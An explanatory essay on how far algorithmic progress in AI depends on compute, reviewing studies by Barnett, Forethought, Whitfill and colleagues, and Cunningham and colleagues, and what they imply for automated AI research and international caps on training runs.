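
In an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, commenters disagreed about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. The study found that algorithms and compute contributed similarly to progress. One commenter took this to mean that halting the largest training runs would at most roughly double the time until advanced AI arrives, because algorithms would keep improving. Another replied that comparisons of old and new systems cannot predict the effect of halting compute, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. This commenter argued that ideas are plentiful and the hard part is discovering which ones work, citing the shortcut connections in ResNet, which researchers had proposed long before anyone had enough compute to benefit from them.

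The first participant answered that researchers do use a lot of compute to find algorithms, but they spread it over many small runs, which a limit on the largest runs would not affect. A third participant pointed out that the largest models were growing so fast that an experiment could seem small next to them and still use an enormous amount of compute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the experiments have to be.

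In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. Where possible, he also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

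| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| ZeRO (divides a model's memory needs among chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
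| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (learning to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |

Barnett then found that about half of these innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

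The dates of the innovations weaken that conclusion. All eight from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 limit, seven of them by a factor of more than 30. The experiments on multi-token prediction took more compute than training GPT-3. The hardware result covers only 23 innovations, none from 2024. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continues, the median will reach about $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

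These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since with less they could run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. But the published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at large scale. For example, the Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula. That is more than five times the table's figure for the Chinchilla scaling law, so the figure cannot include training the model that demonstrated the law.

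Large tests matter because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anson Ho, who quotes the remark in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, adds that other techniques look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, so a small test could have led researchers to reject it. Paino was describing his own experience and didn't give a failure rate, but his account fits a 2025 estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

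Counting innovations also ignores how valuable each one was. The Transformer accounts for most of the measured gain over LSTMs, yet its original experiments used only about a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-2. The largest known gain in language modelling therefore took little compute to discover, but it became so large because developers later trained Transformers with far more compute.

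### Algorithms that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han, who compared model recipes and training corpora from 2019 to 2025, argue that research on model design may have helped mainly by making more compute usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training begins to fail in new ways. Parameter updates can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between them can take too long. Patel and Han list changes to normalization, better starting values for the parameters, and FlashAttention among the innovations that reduced these problems.

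Memory is the simplest case. Training with the Adam optimizer commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its latest gradient and the optimizer's running averages. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would therefore need 2.8 trillion bytes. An H100 chip holds 80 billion, so one chip could not hold all this at once, however long the developer was willing to wait. ZeRO and similar techniques divide this information among many chips without changing the calculation.

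Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations spread training over many chips, and all nine are mathematically equivalent to the methods they replaced. Their compute-equivalent gain is 1 because the older methods need the same number of operations in principle. In practice, developers could not have carried out the largest training runs without techniques like these. Growth accounting records those runs as growth in compute, although they also required better algorithms.

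Most of the nine techniques for using large clusters took almost no computation to develop, because researchers can check that two methods give the same result without training a whole model. But they did need many chips at once. For one technique, they used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

The benefit of changes that keep training stable is harder to measure. A small model may train well without them, so a small experiment shows almost no gain. At a larger scale the old recipe may fail, and no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one. Patel and Han did not test how far the 2019 recipe could have scaled before failing. Their argument is well supported for memory limits, which follow from simple arithmetic, but more speculative for the other changes.

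### Freezing compute

Forethought used figures from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to calculate how much the algorithms that researchers found would have helped if training runs had not grown. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same algorithms would have raised efficiency only 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months. Freezing compute would therefore have roughly halved the pace of efficiency gains.

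The doubling times depend on the period chosen. Both totals measure the gain over LSTMs, and Forethought spreads them over the eight years since the Transformer appeared. Ho's essay gives a gain of 2.23 times per year for the same version of the paper, which implies a period of about 12 years. The doubling times would then be about 10 and 20 months, with the same ratio between them.

The later version of the experiments makes the slowdown a little smaller. In that version, the total gain is 3,360-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and grows with compute $C$ roughly as $C^{0.33}$, which gives about 6,600-fold at $10^{23}$ FLOP and 150-fold at $10^{18}$. On a logarithmic scale, freezing compute at $10^{18}$ FLOP would then have slowed progress by a little over 40%.

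Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, as Forethought points out. In the later version of the paper, improvements that help equally at every scale produce only a 2.6-fold gain between 2017 and 2023, a doubling time of more than four years. A forecaster who expects efficiency to double every 13 months with fixed compute is in effect assuming that researchers will soon find another advance as valuable as the Transformer.

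Better data could make that forecast less pessimistic. Patel and Han found that recipes and corpora together produced a gain of about 15-fold over six years, measured against a reference budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP. That is a doubling time of about 18 months, excluding any gain from replacing LSTMs. Their result can't simply be added to Forethought's calculation because they measured benchmark scores instead of loss, but it does show that small models kept improving after the Transformer.

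The frozen-compute calculation also assumes that researchers would have found the same algorithms at the same time. It removes the benefit of using Transformers at larger scale but not the benefit of larger experiments in finding new algorithms. The 155-fold figure is too high if researchers needed growing compute to make their discoveries, and too low if researchers limited to $10^{18}$ FLOP would have found other methods that suited that budget better.

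### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how compute affects discovery. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model has two equations:

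$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the compute for experiments. The first equation relates the time horizon to effective compute. In the second, $\lambda$ sets how much running more experiments helps, and $\beta$ sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

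Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That ratio is constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so steady growth requires

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the yearly increases in $\ln A$ and $\ln E$. Now suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, and that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by $\eta$%. The time horizon then grows at the rate

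$$g_Y = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Halving the growth of compute therefore eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

The paper also estimates algorithmic progress in the usual way, as a residual, and gets about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, growth accounting attributes 47% of progress to algorithms. In the causal model, however, slower growth in compute would reduce the progress credited to algorithms as well as the progress credited to compute. Both results can be correct, because growth accounting divides up past progress, while the causal model predicts what would happen if compute grew at a different rate.

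The causal result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits discovery. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and did not test it. They did test whether time horizon rises with training compute in a straight line on log-log axes. It roughly does in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although the lines flatten somewhat for the largest models. This supports the first equation but is not evidence about what drives algorithmic progress.

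Another version of the model includes human researchers, with labour given about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff numbers assumed to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference here partly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. It could matter much more if AI systems did the research and their numbers grew quickly.

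OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its own spending imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. One model uses these forecasts to estimate how long a slowdown might delay progress. In the model, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The dates assume that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months on the old trend, as it did between 2019 and 2025, so faster recent growth would make them earlier.

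### When algorithms have to wait for compute

Another possibility is that researchers find better algorithms but lack the training compute to benefit from them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple equations, in which $T$ stands for training compute:

$$\text{capability} = A \times T \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

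A better algorithm always helps in the first, but in the second it helps only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. If $T$ is 100 in arbitrary units, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. If the developer later doubles $T$ to 200 with $A$ still at 200, capability rises to 40,000.

Dividing capability by compute gives 100 before the increase in $T$ and 200 after it. A researcher who used the first equation would attribute this doubling to better algorithms, even though only compute changed.

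Cunningham and colleagues consider the first equation wrong because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but they present the second as an extreme case. The experiments support a milder dependence on compute than the second equation implies. Transformers already had a clear advantage in small training runs, and nobody has found a level of compute at which better algorithms stop helping.

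They also suggest that the pattern may exist because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed methods that work best at large scale. If so, the need for scale partly reflects what researchers were looking for, an effect economists call directed technical change. With a long-term limit on compute, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

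One of the two researchers behind the image-classifier study made a similar point in the online discussion. Techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and few people try to get the best results from a small budget. Compute may therefore limit progress less than data on published systems suggest. The researcher also said that their equation assumes algorithms and compute can substitute for each other, which they could not infer from the data.

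There is little evidence on what researchers could achieve if they concentrated on small budgets. Karpathy's nanochat offers a rough guide. It achieved a saving of at least 22-fold over GPT-2 after seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year. Far more people work on frontier models, and they might make faster progress if they worked on small budgets instead. But nanochat also uses methods and data that others developed with larger budgets, so its rate does not show how fast progress would be if all research had small budgets.

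The gains of 2025, which Ho attributes largely to better data, came without much growth in training compute. They are evidence against the second equation as a description of all progress. But developers' total computing capacity kept growing, so the gains do not show that discovery can continue without more experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

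### Automated research and caps on training runs

How much algorithmic progress depends on compute affects whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement would have to speed up research enough for the next one to come sooner. Many analyses express this condition as $r > 1$, where $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

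Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve $r$ and could easily prevent acceleration. Ho points out that some existing estimates of $r$ assume efficiency rises threefold a year, while his best guess is now tenfold. Because $r$ is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, this correction would multiply $r$ by about 2.1, almost exactly cancelling the halving. Ho still considers an explosive acceleration possible, but less likely than he did before.

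Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers think this is an overestimate. Their calculation uses the equation in which better algorithms always help. If algorithms can't improve without more compute, the required increase is probably higher.

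If algorithmic progress depends on scale, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than fast algorithmic progress suggests. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after five years a run at the limit would be equivalent to one using today's methods and 243 times as much compute. At half that pace on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, the factor would be only 16. The slower pace would also weaken the case for restricting research on algorithms, as the proposal does.

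Forethought is more doubtful about plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress, because a method that depends on scale becomes easier to notice as training runs get larger. With today's compute budgets, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

Barnett's data concern limits on the compute that researchers can use for experiments, whereas a cap on the size of a single run would leave them free to do many smaller ones. If such a cap lasted for years, researchers would also have a strong reason to develop methods that work well in runs under the cap, and efficiency at that scale could then rise by more than 16-fold in five years.
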